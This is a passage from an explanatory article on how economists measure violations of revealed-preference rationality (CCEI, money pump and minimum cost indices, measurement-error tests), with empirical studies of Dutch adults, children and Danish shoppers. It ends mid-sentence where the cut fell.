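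That tolerance is also the index's main weakness. Dean compares two consumers who each spend 10 at prices (2, 2) and then 10 at prices (3, 1). Both buy the bundle (3, 1) the second time, but the first time one buys (1, 4) and the other buys (2, 3). At the second prices, the first consumer's earlier bundle would have cost 7 and the other's would have cost 9. Both consumers score 1/2, although the first passed up a saving of 3 and the other a saving of only 1.

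The money pump index adds up these savings. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, who introduced it in a study of supermarket purchases, imagine a trader who does the opposite of the shopper. The trader buys (4, 2) for 8 at the first visit's prices and (2, 4) for 8 at the second's, then sells the shopper each bundle for the 10 that the shopper actually paid. The profit is 4, or 0.2 of the 20 that the shopper spent. For a cycle of n purchases, the index is

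[p¹·(x¹ − x²) + p²·(x² − x³) + … + pⁿ·(xⁿ − x¹)] / [p¹·x¹ + … + pⁿ·xⁿ].

This gives a score for each cycle, and a record can contain many cycles. With 26 purchases, there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles. To get one number per person, a researcher has to combine the scores, for instance by taking their mean or median.

*Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016) instead measures the lowest total cost of breaking every cycle by ignoring comparisons. The cost of ignoring a comparison is the difference in price between the bundle bought and the bundle rejected. In the example, ignoring either comparison breaks the cycle at a cost of 2, so the minimum cost index is 2/20 = 0.1. The gap between the money pump and the minimum cost widens in longer cycles. If someone passes up savings of $1, $1 and $10 around a cycle of three, the money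 pump is $12, but the minimum cost is $1. Finding the minimum gets hard when cycles overlap, since one comparison can belong to several of them. *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* (Shiozawa, 2015) connects this task to a well-known computer science problem, removing the set of links with the smallest total weight from a network so that no loops remain. No known method solves that problem both quickly and exactly.

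*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proposes the swaps index as a single measure of both inconsistency and the harm it does to the chooser. The index can be calculated without prices. If a diner orders from several menus, any ranking of the dishes can be scored by counting the dishes on each menu that rank above the one ordered, then adding up the counts. The index is the lowest score that any ranking can achieve.

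A budget contains infinitely many bundles, so the index measures areas. Suppose a utility function ranks (2, 4) above (4, 2). Then on the second visit, the shopper passed up (2, 4) and every affordable bundle with at least as much of both foods. Those bundles form a triangle with an area of 1, out of 25 for the whole budget set. The opposite ranking gives the same figure for the first visit. So at best, the shopper overlooked 4% of one budget.

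### Why the numbers differ

The indices disagree partly because they use different scales. A perfect score is 1 for the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index, and 0 for the money pump and minimum cost indices. But they can also disagree about which of two people is less consistent. Suppose a second shopper makes the same first purchase, then spends 16 on 8 kilos of rice at prices (2, 1). The rice would have cost 8 on the first visit, when the shopper spent 10, and the first purchase, (2, 4), would have cost 8 on the second visit.

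| | Second purchase (4, 2) | Second purchase (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Houtman-Maks index | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Money pump index | 4/20 = 0.2 | 10/26 ≈ 0.38 |
| Minimum cost index | 2/20 = 0.1 | 2/26 ≈ 0.08 |

The second shopper looks much worse by the money pump index and slightly better by the minimum cost index. Echenique and colleagues explain that the CCEI breaks a cycle at its weakest link. Once e is low enough to remove the saving of 2 on the first visit, the size of the other saving doesn't matter. The minimum cost index also leaves out the larger saving, and it divides by a larger total. A person can add any number of equally bad or milder violations without lowering their CCEI, because an e low enough to remove the worst violation removes these too.

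The CCEI can be 1 even though the data violate GARP, if the violation depends on a comparison between two bundles that cost the same. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) give an example in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*. A consumer spends 12 on (4, 4) at prices (2, 1), when (2, 5) would have cost 9, and then spends 12 on (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), when (4, 4) would also have cost 12. These choices violate GARP, but at any e below 1 the second comparison no longer counts, so the CCEI is 1. If the consumer had bought a few grams less of the first good and a few grams more of the second on the first occasion, that bundle would have cost slightly over 12 on the second occasion, and GARP would hold.

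Chen and colleagues prove that if an index gives a perfect score only to data that a well-behaved utility function can rationalise, it must jump somewhere when the data change by a tiny amount. The Houtman-Maks index jumps, in this case from 1 to 1/2. The CCEI, Varian's index and the swaps index change smoothly, so they give perfect scores to some data that no such function can rationalise. A perfect score on these three still guarantees that arbitrarily small changes to the purchased bundles could remove any violation.

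The amount of money at stake can still be large. In one version of an example from Echenique and colleagues, a consumer spends 100, 100 and 1,000 on three occasions. In the first two comparisons in the cycle, the bundle passed over cost as much as the one chosen, but in the third it cost only 10. The CCEI is 1, while the money pump index is 990/1,200, or about 0.83.

Experimenters can avoid exact ties by drawing prices at random. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes 1 − CCEI as a penalty for inconsistent choices by language models. He proves that if prices come from a continuous distribution and every choice uses up its budget, then with probability one the CCEI equals 1 exactly when GARP holds.

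The choice of index may matter less for some questions than for others. Chen and colleagues estimated how much more of other drinks American households would need to make up for a 25% cut in soda. The CCEI, Varian's index and the Houtman-Maks index gave broadly similar estimates, though Varian's index gave the narrowest range.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Afriat and Varian read the CCEI as a measure of waste, so that a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes up to a fifth of the budget on each occasion. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) gives a formula for this reading. For any utility function U, let cᵗ be the least that the consumer could have spent at prices pᵗ on a bundle as good as xᵗ. Then

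1 − CCEI = the smallest value, over all U, of maxₜ (pᵗ·xᵗ − cᵗ)/(pᵗ·xᵗ).

The formula finds the worst occasion under the utility function most favourable to the shopper, so it doesn't determine the total waste. If the shopper in the example likes (2, 4) and (4, 2) equally, they may have wasted 2 on both visits, because each time they could have bought the other bundle for 8. If they slightly prefer (2, 4), the first purchase may have been perfect and the second may have wasted a little over 2. The same CCEI is therefore compatible with a loss of 20% of all spending or of about 10%. The loss could also be far greater, because the shopper's real tastes may be nothing like the most favourable utility function. For example, someone who consistently buys food they dislike can have a CCEI of 1.

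In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), Echenique calls it questionable to read the CCEI as a measure of wasted money. He also objects to using it to rank people by rationality or to say how much more rational one person is than another. The shopper who bought 8 kilos of rice illustrates the problem with measuring waste this way. That shopper's CCEI is 0.8, which implies 20% waste, but swapping the two purchases would have provided the same food for 38% less.

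Echenique also shows that a person with less stable preferences can have a higher CCEI. Suppose that a shopper's tastes determine what share of a budget of 10 goes on rice. The shopper in the example spent 20% on rice at the first visit and 80% at the second. Another shopper's tastes swing further, from 90% to 10%, so this shopper buys (9, 0.5) at prices (1, 2) and (0.5, 9) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle would have cost 18.5 on the other visit, which is over the budget, so there is no violation and the CCEI is 1. This shopper's tastes happened to move towards whichever food was cheap, so the purchases look like a sensible response to prices.

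Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that they see no difficulty in interpreting the index. They start from a different definition of success, called cost-rationalisation. A utility function cost-rationalises a purchase if every bundle at least as good as the one bought would have cost at least as much. For well-behaved utility functions, the same data pass this test as pass the usual one. They argue that their definition suits grocery receipts better because a researcher rarely sees everything a person buys, and a sensible shopper would want to get a given amount of satisfaction from food cheaply and have more money left for other things.

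On their reading, a CCEI of 0.9 means that some well-behaved utility function limits the possible saving on every occasion to about 10%, and that no such function sets a materially lower limit. These savings exclude any that come from changing when purchases are made. Suppose a consumer buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). Swapping the two bundles would have reduced the total bill from 10 to 8, but the consumer may have wanted more food during a holiday, when prices happened to be high. The same defence applies to the shopper who could have saved 38% by swapping purchases. This reading gives the CCEI an exact meaning, but it doesn't answer the complaint about ranking people, because a bound on the waste at each person's worst occasion is little guide to who chooses more consistently overall.

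Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, gives the CCEI a psychological meaning. According to the Weber-Fechner law, people notice a difference between two lights or two weights only if the ratio between them is large enough. Dziewulski applies this to bundles of goods. The consumer has a stable underlying ranking, but is sure to notice that a scaled-up bundle is better than the original only if it is larger by at least a factor λ. The smallest λ that accounts for the data is 1/CCEI. With a CCEI of 0.8, λ is 1.25, so the consumer may overlook an increase of less than 25% in the size of a bundle.

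The two definitions match because shrinking the budget by a fifth has the same effect as shrinking every affordable bundle by a fifth. If the chosen bundle is at least as good as all the shrunken ones, the shopper may have failed to notice that some full-sized bundle was better. The equivalence holds however the data were produced, so a CCEI of 0.8 is no evidence that the shopper has trouble telling bundles apart.

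Even if we interpret these scores as measures of waste, we have to choose whether to measure waste as a percentage of the budget or in dollars. A household that wastes 5% of a large budget may lose more money than one that wastes 10% of a small budget. Studies often correlate rationality scores with income or education, and Allen and Rehbeck (2019) found in *Measuring Rationality* that these correlations can change sign when researchers switch from percentages to dollars. Experimental data were less sensitive to the switch.

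### Measuring slopes instead of budgets

A different approach compares the consumer's trade-offs with the prices. If someone is choosing optimally between two goods and buys some of each, the rate at which they would willingly exchange one for the other, called the marginal rate of substitution, equals the price ratio. Economists call this a first-order condition. de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, let the two differ by a limited factor. The data pass at tolerance ε if some utility function satisfies, for every purchase and every pair of goods,

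1 − ε ≤ (marginal rate of substitution)/(price ratio) ≤ 1/(1 − ε).

The paper's index is the smallest ε that works. The paper shows that this is essentially the only measure of the gap between two goods that stays the same whether quantities are in kilos or pounds and prices are in dollars or cents.

In the rice and lentil example the index is 0.5. Rice cost half as much as lentils on the first visit. If the shopper had thought the two foods cost the same, (4, 2) would not have looked cheaper than (2, 4), and there would be no violation. Misjudging this one price ratio by a factor of two would therefore explain the violation. The costs of the two bundles differ by much less than a factor of two, because (4, 2) has more rice but fewer lentils than (2, 4), and the two changes partly offset each other.

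This index is always at least as large as 1 − CCEI, so a small departure from the first-order conditions implies a small loss by the CCEI, but not the reverse. de Clippel and Rozen applied both measures to an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each divided 25 budgets between two equally likely payoffs. For 15% of all pairs of participants, the two measures differed in which person they ranked as more rational. The new index also works when prices vary with quantity, where it is unclear what shrinking a budget would mean. It requires assuming that people like mixtures, which purchase data cannot be used to test. Without that assumption, an indifference curve could have the right slope at the chosen bundle and still bend the wrong way, and every dataset would pass. The assumption is unnecessary if the gap represents only a mistake about prices.

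Aguiar and Serrano (2015), in *Slutsky Matrix Norms and Revealed Preference Tests of Consumer Behaviour*, measure departures from utility maximisation using the Slutsky matrix, which records how purchases of each good change when a price rises and the consumer gets just enough extra money to afford the old bundle. For a utility maximiser, the matrix is symmetric, so a small rise in the price of rice affects lentil purchases as much as an equal rise in the price of lentils affects rice purchases. It is also negative semidefinite, which implies that a consumer compensated in this way never buys more of a good because its own price has risen. Their index is the size of the smallest correction that gives the matrix the properties of a utility maximiser's.

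The correction also shows what kind of failure occurred. If the data contain only cycles of two purchases, as with rice and lentils, none of the correction is in the symmetry part. If they contain only longer cycles, as with rice, lentils and beans, all of it is. In one experiment, Aguiar and Serrano found that symmetry failures were more common than violations of the weak axiom. But the method requires the consumer's entire demand function. A researcher with a finite list of purchases has to fill in the rest, and the size of the correction depends partly on how they do it.

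### Where 0.90 and 0.95 came from

Researchers need a cut-off to say whether someone is close enough to maximising utility. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, report that there is no consensus on the cut-off and that most studies use a CCEI of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99.

The 0.95 threshold comes from Varian. In a footnote to *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian says that how small a departure has to be depends on the problem, but suggests that 5%, the "magic number" of significance tests, is probably reasonable. With the hospital data, Varian chose 95% "perhaps for sentimental reasons". The 5% in the CCEI is a share of a budget, which is unrelated to the 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis in a significance test.

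Varian was also counting individual choices, 98% of which were at least 95% efficient. Later studies apply the cut-off to a person's CCEI, which is a stricter test because one week of inefficient choices is enough to put the person below it. Only 34 of the 38 patients (89%) have a CCEI of at least 0.95.

The 0.90 cut-off has a slightly stronger justification. Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv adopted it in 2007 because most simulated random choosers in their experiment scored below it. This supports using 0.90 with their budgets and number of choices, but random purchases can easily score higher where budgets seldom cross. Cherchye and colleagues instead calculate a separate cut-off for each person by reshuffling that person's own choices. A fixed cut-off is also harder to meet over fifty purchases than over ten, because an extra purchase can create new cycles but can't remove old ones, so a person's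 CCEI can only stay the same or fall as purchases are added.

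## The view that violations show poor decision-making

Economists normally explain different choices by different tastes, budgets, information or beliefs. If one household saves and another spends, the second may care less about the future, so an economist has no grounds to call its spending a mistake. A violation of GARP seems to give stronger grounds for criticism. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) argues that if no utility function fits a person's choices, the choices can't be purposeful, so they are of low quality whatever the person wants.

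### The argument from waste

The rice and lentil shopper bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2), each time paying 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. They wasted money on the second visit if they like (2, 4) at least as much as (4, 2), and on the first if they like (4, 2) at least as much as (2, 4). So an observer can tell that the shopper wasted at least 2 without knowing which bundle they prefer.

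The same argument applies to longer cycles. The shopper who bought rice, then lentils, then beans must like one of the three at least as much as the others. If it is lentils, they shouldn't have paid 2 for rice when lentils cost 1. If it is beans, they shouldn't have bought lentils, and if it is rice, they shouldn't have bought beans.

The criticism that violations show poor decision-making doesn't depend on the observer's values. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) say they mean that people fail to follow their own preferences and so "leave money on the table", not that their decisions are poor in the paternalistic sense, where an expert thinks a choice unwise.

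The argument assumes that the shopper knew the prices and ranked the bundles the same way on every visit. It also assumes that they had a ranking at all. If a shopper has no view about whether (2, 4) is better than, worse than or as good as (4, 2), we can't say they passed up something at least as good.

### Money pumps

Another argument is that inconsistent people can be exploited. Choi and colleagues write that others can "pump" an indefinite amount of money out of someone who makes intransitive decisions, and give this as a reason to treat GARP as a crucial test.

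Suppose someone prefers a bag of rice to a bag of lentils, lentils to beans, and beans to rice. They own a bag of rice. A trader offers them beans for the rice and a penny, and they accept because they prefer beans. The trader then offers lentils for the beans and a penny, and finally rice for the lentils and a penny. They accept both times and end up with the bag of rice they started with but three pennies less, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

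The money pump works only if the person has all three preferences at once, will pay to act on each of them, keeps them throughout the trades and doesn't see what is going on. A cycle in past purchases doesn't show that any of these conditions hold. If one of the purchases was a mistake, the person will turn down the matching trade. If their tastes changed between purchases, their current preferences may not form a cycle. Someone who does have cyclic preferences can still notice where the trades are leading and stop.

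The money pump index has the same limitation, because its imaginary trader must know every purchase in advance and have access to the prices from every visit. The index therefore measures savings the shopper missed, and nobody could use the receipts to take that money from them today.

The argument from waste is the stronger of the two because it doesn't require a trader. But it only concerns purchases the person has already made. To conclude that the person is a poor decision-maker, we need evidence that violations go together with other signs of poor decision-making. Researchers have looked for this evidence by comparing violations with people's age, schooling and wealth.

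### The Dutch experiment

De Clippel and Rozen reanalysed data from an experiment that Choi and colleagues ran with 1,182 Dutch adults. The participants belonged to the CentERpanel, an online survey panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, they saw a straight line on a graph and clicked on it to divide a budget between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each had an even chance. The computer drew the lines at random, so in most rounds the same budget bought more points in one account than in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid €0.25 for each point in the winning account.

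The task requires no outside knowledge, and everyone faces the same odds. The researchers wanted to rule out differences in information, beliefs and budgets, so that a low score would more plausibly reflect poor decision-making.

The average CCEI was 0.881. In a 2010 draft, Choi and colleagues reported that 45% of participants scored above 0.95. In an earlier version of the experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 rounds, and more rounds make a high score harder to get.

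The table gives the estimated differences between groups, holding the other characteristics fixed.

| Group | Comparison group | Difference in CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 to 64 | Under 35 | −0.052 |
| Aged 65 or over | Under 35 | −0.051 |
| Vocational college or university | Primary or lower secondary school | +0.026 |
| Household income of €5,000 or more a month | Under €2,500 a month | +0.033 |
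| Women | Men | −0.024 |

These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. All the characteristics together explain only about 7% of the variation in scores, so we can predict little about someone's consistency from their age, schooling and income. Older people were much more likely to give up on the experiment: 46% of those who quit were 65 or over, against 20% of those who finished. But the estimates hardly changed when the researchers corrected for who took part.

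### Consistency and wealth

Choi and colleagues then asked whether people with high scores do better outside the experiment. They looked at household wealth because it depends on many decisions of different kinds. For each household, they used the score of the person most involved in its finances.

In the main sample of 517 households, a CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, comparing households with similar incomes and family structures whose financial decision-makers were similar in age, education and occupation. Other specifications gave estimates between 15% and 19%. The 18% estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to over 30%.

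Consistent people might be wealthier because they earned more in the past or are more careful by temperament. The researchers could not control for every such difference, but they tested whether adding measures of several changed their estimate. It barely changed when they added past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness, or how likely people thought they were to live to 80. It fell somewhat when they added scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Those scores correlated only weakly with the CCEI (0.19), so consistency doesn't seem to be just another measure of intelligence.

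Higher scorers were also more likely to own their home, by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation in score. Dutch tax rules strongly favour homeowners, so the researchers see owning a home as a sign of good financial decisions.

The checks make it less likely that income or temperament explains the link, but they don't show that consistency makes people wealthier. Managing more money could instead make people more consistent, by giving them practice at the kind of trade-off the experiment presents. Wealth is also an awkward measure of decision quality for a theory meant to allow for any tastes, since someone who would rather travel now than leave money to their children can make good decisions and still have little wealth.

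### Children, schooling and national comparisons

If violations reflect a lack of skill, children should commit more of them than adults. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) tested 31 second graders (aged about 7) and 42 sixth graders (aged about 11) in Oregon schools, along with 55 undergraduates. Each participant chose one bundle of potato chip bags and juice boxes from each of 11 lists, knowing they would keep one of the bundles they chose.

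| | Choices involved in a violation (average, out of 11) | Participants with no violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choosers | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Even the youngest children did much better than simulated choosers that picked bundles at random with the same frequencies as the real participants. The number of violations halved between ages 7 and 11 and then hardly changed. By the CCEI, though, the second graders were almost level with the undergraduates, so their extra violations can't have been very large. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that 26% of second graders can choose rationally, because more of them might fail a harder test.

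The participants also had two chances to change their choices. Among second graders who began with the same number of violations, those who changed more choices ended up with fewer violations. We would expect this if some violations were mistakes that the children could correct on a second look. The older groups did not show this pattern.

Children differ from adults in many ways besides skill, and people who stay in school longer may have been more consistent to begin with. A randomised trial in Malawi avoids the second problem. J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* summarises the trial, which Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues published in 2018. In 2012, the researchers randomly selected classrooms in 33 public secondary schools and offered the girls in them a year's tuition and a cash stipend, together worth about $70 per student. Four years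 later, they asked 2,812 women who had been in 9th or 10th grade to divide money between risky payoffs and between earlier and later payments.

Those who had been offered support in 9th grade scored 3.3 percentage points higher for consistency in the risk task and 3.1 points higher in the task about timing. They were also less likely to drop out of school and 14 percentage points more likely to pass the national exam. Changes in cognitive ability, personality and preferences explained only about a third of the improvement in consistency.

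The 10th graders received the same support, but neither their schooling nor their consistency improved. This makes it less likely that the money alone raised the younger girls' scores. The trial is the best evidence that consistency is partly a skill people can learn, although more schooling may also make an unfamiliar numerical task easier to follow.

Comparisons between countries provide weaker evidence. In *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites*, Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues (2023) gave students at elite universities in the United States and Tanzania choices between risky payoffs. A utility function could largely rationalise the choices of most students in both groups, but the American students' choices were substantially more consistent. The gap was much smaller than on a standard test of cognitive ability, which offered no reward for right answers. An earlier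 version of the study, *Is there a development gap in rationality?* (2014), found very small or no significant differences in consistency. The size of the gap is therefore unclear, but both versions found that a cognitive test would exaggerate it.

### Anxious shoppers in Denmark

Crawford and Pless looked for signs of poor decision-making in a year of everyday shopping by 1,664 Danish households, with purchases recorded by barcode and by day. The households had also answered questions about stress, self-control and money worries. Their average CCEI was 0.51. Echenique and colleagues had found an average of 0.97 in supermarket data, but they had grouped products and combined purchases by month, which gives each household far fewer chances to violate GARP.

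Households that reported more stress and anxiety had higher CCEI scores, as did those that worried more about money. With age, income, education and household composition held fixed, one extra unit on either scale was associated with a CCEI about 0.017 higher. Crawford and Pless suggest that worried people pay closer attention to prices. Adding all seven of their psychological measures increased the share of variation explained only from 9.2% to 10.2%.

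Older people and women scored lower, as in the Dutch experiment. But education made no difference, and households with higher incomes scored slightly lower. If the two studies measure the same ability, it is hard to explain why higher-income households scored higher in the Dutch experiment and lower in this one.

The Danish scores also depend heavily on guessed prices. The data include an item's price only on days when the household bought it, and for the average household 98% of the prices were missing. Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a random draw from the prices observed for that item, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. Households weren't responding to these randomly drawn prices, so the draws may have created some of the violations. Crawford and Pless conclude that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets, but even with perfect price data, a score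 of 0.51 would not mean that half the year's spending was wasted, because the CCEI reflects a household's worst violation.

The households' tastes may instead have changed from day to day, and Crawford and Pless accept that this would explain the violations just as well. They still treat violations as overpayment because they can calculate an overpayment from prices and quantities, whereas nobody can observe a change in tastes. But being able to calculate an overpayment is not evidence that shoppers overpaid.

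They also argue that if the low scores were a by-product of using daily data, the scores wouldn't be related to people's emotional states. But anxiety could be related to how stable someone's tastes are. An anxious person who buys the same things every week will have few violations even if they never look at a price.

### Consistent but wrong

People can also be perfectly consistent and choose badly. In the Dutch experiment, someone who put everything into the same account in every round would have a CCEI of 1, and about 2.5% of participants came close to doing this. In rounds where that account was the more expensive one, they might have taken an even chance of 50 points when they could have had an even chance of 100.

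Harbaugh and colleagues first tried using economics graduate students and faculty as the adults in their study. Most of these economists chose bundles at the extreme ends of the lists, and later explained that they knew this would keep their choices consistent with GARP. They cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred.

Choi and colleagues agree that consistency is "necessary, but not sufficient" for good decisions, and add a stricter test. Since the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, a sensible person should care about the amounts and not about which account they are in. They therefore added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and calculated the CCEI for all 50 choices together. Someone who took 50 points in the red account when they could have had 100 in the blue now also appears to have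 taken 50 in the blue when they could have had 100 in the red. These two choices violate GARP. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733 on this test.

The stricter score ought to be a better measure of decision quality, because it also catches obvious mistakes. Yet it did not help predict wealth once the researchers controlled for the ordinary CCEI. They suggest that the stricter score measures the same ability less precisely. The ordinary CCEI may instead be related to wealth for reasons other than the quality of people's decisions.

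Consistency is probably not necessary for good decision-making either. Comparing prices takes effort, and a shopper who ignores small differences may be better off overall despite a few violations. Someone whose tastes depend on their mood can choose the best option every time and still violate GARP. Choi and colleagues themselves list simple rules of thumb and shifting preferences among the causes of violations, which makes it hard to treat every violation as a sign of poor decision-making.

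Their best reply is that the experiment leaves little room for these excuses. The odds and payoffs were fixed and known, and participants did not learn the result of any round until the end, so they had little reason to change their minds. The reply is much weaker for a year of groceries, when appetites, guests and the contents of the cupboard change from day to day. It also does not rule out slips. In their 2010 draft, Choi and colleagues compared the participants with simulated choosers whose preferences had small random disturbances, and concluded that many people's violations were small enough to come from a "trembling hand".

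## The view that violations come from error in measurement, perception or execution

If a trembling hand caused the violations in the Dutch experiment, the participants had consistent preferences but sometimes clicked in the wrong place. Other errors, by the person or in the data, could also make consistent preferences look inconsistent. On this view, a utility function would rationalise the choices if we knew what the person actually bought and paid, or what they meant to buy and thought they were paying.

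### Four kinds of error

| Error | What the record fails to show | Where the error lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrecorded quantity | The amount the person bought | Data | A household misremembers its spending in a survey |
| Misrecorded price | The price the person paid | Data | A shopper uses a coupon that the researcher can't see |
| Trembling-hand error | The amount the person meant to buy | Chooser | A participant clicks next to the intended point |
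| Misperception | The price the person had in mind | Chooser | A participant misjudges the slope of a budget line |

An unrecorded coupon could explain the rice and lentil purchases. The recorded price of lentils was 2 on the first visit, when the shopper bought (2, 4). If the shopper had a coupon for 1.20 off each kilo, the price paid was 0.80. The purchase then cost 5.20, and (4, 2) would have cost 5.60. Since (4, 2) was not cheaper on that visit, the violation disappears.

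Aguiar and Kashaev's *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2021) gives the most general method for dealing with all four errors. The evidence they collect suggests that errors in the data are common. When Einav, Leibtag and Nevo compared one panel of American shoppers with a retailer's records, about 90% of the quantities were exactly right but only about half of the prices were. Surveys measure quantities less accurately, because they usually ask households what they spent, and researchers then divide the answer by a price index. Alan and Browning estimated that measurement error accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in consumption growth in one American survey.

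Aguiar and Kashaev write all four errors as the recorded value minus the true one, but "true" has two meanings. For errors in the data, the true value is what happened at the till. When the chooser makes the error, it is what the person intended or believed, and the receipt may be accurate. A shopper whose violation is explained by a coupon did nothing wrong, while one whose violation is explained by a slip may have consistent preferences but still bought the wrong thing.

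### Varian's test for misrecorded quantities

In 1985 Varian proposed a test of whether errors in quantities could plausibly explain a violation. Its null hypothesis is that the true quantities satisfy GARP. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a version in which each error is a percentage of the recorded quantity.

The first step is to find the smallest changes in the quantities that would restore GARP, as measured by the sum of their squares. For the rice and lentil purchases, (2, 4) and (4, 2), the best solution cuts the rice in the first purchase by 4% and the lentils by 16%, and raises both quantities in the second purchase by 8%. This gives (1.92, 3.36) and (4.32, 2.16). At the first visit's prices both bundles now cost 8.64, so the slightest further change makes the second bundle the more expensive one and removes the violation. The sum of squares is

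0.04² + 0.16² + 0.08² + 0.08² = 0.04.

The second step compares this figure with the errors we would expect. Varian assumed that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance σ². Their sum of squares divided by σ² then follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each recorded quantity. With four quantities, the result is below 9.49 in 95% of cases.

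If the true quantities satisfy GARP, the sum of squares of the actual errors can't be less than 0.04, because no smaller changes would restore GARP. So the test rejects utility maximisation if 0.04/σ² is greater than 9.49, which happens when σ, the standard deviation of the errors, is below about 6.5%. A researcher who thinks σ is 10% gets 0.04/0.01 = 4 and can't reject utility maximisation, while one who thinks it is 5% gets 16 and rejects it.

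Researchers rarely know σ, so Varian suggested reporting the value at which the test's result changes, here 6.5%, and comparing it with one's beliefs about the quality of the data. The test is also conservative, because it compares the smallest errors that could explain the data with a cut-off meant for the actual errors, which may be much larger. It therefore rejects a true hypothesis less than 5% of the time, but it also fails to reject some false ones.

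Later versions are easier to compute. Fleissig and Whitney (2005) and Jones and Edgerton (2009) look for the smallest amount of money, F, that restores consistency when added to every cost difference in the Afriat inequalities. In the example, F is 2, the saving the shopper passed up on each visit. The researcher simulates measurement errors many times, records their largest effect on any cost difference each time, and rejects utility maximisation if F exceeds this effect in at least 95% of the simulations. This test is even more conservative than Varian's.

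### Coupons in the supermarket

Echenique and colleagues designed a test for misrecorded prices to go with their money pump index. Their data covered purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city over two years from June 1991. The prices were shelf prices, which customers paid in 86% of transactions. Most of the differences came from coupons, which the data showed only if the household used them.

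Suppose that a household chose the best bundles, x¹ and x², at the true prices q¹ and q². Echenique and colleagues assume that an extra dollar was worth the same to the household on both occasions. Swapping the two bundles then could not have saved money, so

(q¹ − q²)·(x¹ − x²) ≤ 0.

The recorded prices are p = q + ε, where q is the vector of true prices and ε is a normally distributed error. The money pump at recorded prices is (p¹ − p²)·(x¹ − x²). If the household maximises utility, the money pump is at most (ε¹ − ε²)·(x¹ − x²), the part that comes from the errors.

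In the rice and lentil example the money pump is 4. The bundles differ by 2 kilos of each food, so price errors with standard deviation σ give the money pump an error with standard deviation 4σ. The test rejects utility maximisation at the 5% level if 4 is more than 1.645 × 4σ, which means σ is below about 0.61. Since the prices are 1 and 2, the errors would have to be large to explain this violation.

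Echenique and colleagues looked for cycles of up to four purchases across 26 four-week periods, and 396 of the 494 households had at least one violation. The average money pump was about 6% of spending, or $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213.

The standard deviation of the coupon discounts was about 1.1 cents per unit. With σ set to that value, no violation was large enough to reject utility maximisation. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that their test rejects too rarely because it relies on an upper limit. To see how much this mattered, they reduced σ, and had to cut it to a fifth of the observed value before the test rejected utility maximisation for about 5% of the violations.

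The assumption about the value of money doesn't weaken this result, because it makes the hypothesis stricter and dropping it would only make rejection harder. The assumption that price errors are unrelated to purchases is less realistic, since people often buy a good because they have a coupon for it. But the recorded price is then too high for the goods they bought, which makes coupons more likely to create violations.

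Older, poorer and less educated households had larger money pumps. Purely random price errors would not produce this pattern, although differences in coupon use could.

### A test for errors that average out

Both of these tests require a normal distribution and a value for σ, but Aguiar and Kashaev's test requires neither. Their null hypothesis is that each person in the population has their own fixed utility function, and that each person's true prices and quantities fit the model exactly. They add only the centring condition that certain errors average zero across the population in every period.

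The condition depends on the data. For surveys, Aguiar and Kashaev require the average error in total spending to be zero, so households can overstate what they spend on food as long as, on average, they understate other spending by the same amount. For experiments, they require either the average slip in each quantity or the average misperception of each price to be zero.

Some restriction on the errors is necessary, because without one a researcher could make any dataset fit by inventing errors.

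A centring condition can rule out a model such as exponential discounting, which shrinks the weight on later periods by a constant factor. Suppose the data show every household buying (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and then (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), after adjusting for interest. An exponential discounter who gives the future no more weight than the present would never buy more kilos in total after both prices doubled, so each household's true total must not rise. But if recorded total spending is right on average, true spending averaged 2 and then 8, which bought an average of 2 kilos and then 4. No set of errors can satisfy both requirements, so the model fails.

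Real data need a statistical test. For a survey, it works as follows.

1. For each household, consider every set of true quantities that would fit the model, with any utility function and discount factor.
2. Calculate the errors in total spending that each set implies, one for each period, and take a weighted average over all the sets. The weights are proportional to exp(γ·g), where g lists the errors and γ is a list of adjustable numbers. Raising a number in γ gives more weight to sets in which the household overstated its spending in that period.
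3. Average the results over all households, and choose γ to bring these averages as close to zero as possible, relative to their sampling variation.
4. Reject the model if the remaining gap is too large.

In symbols, the test statistic is

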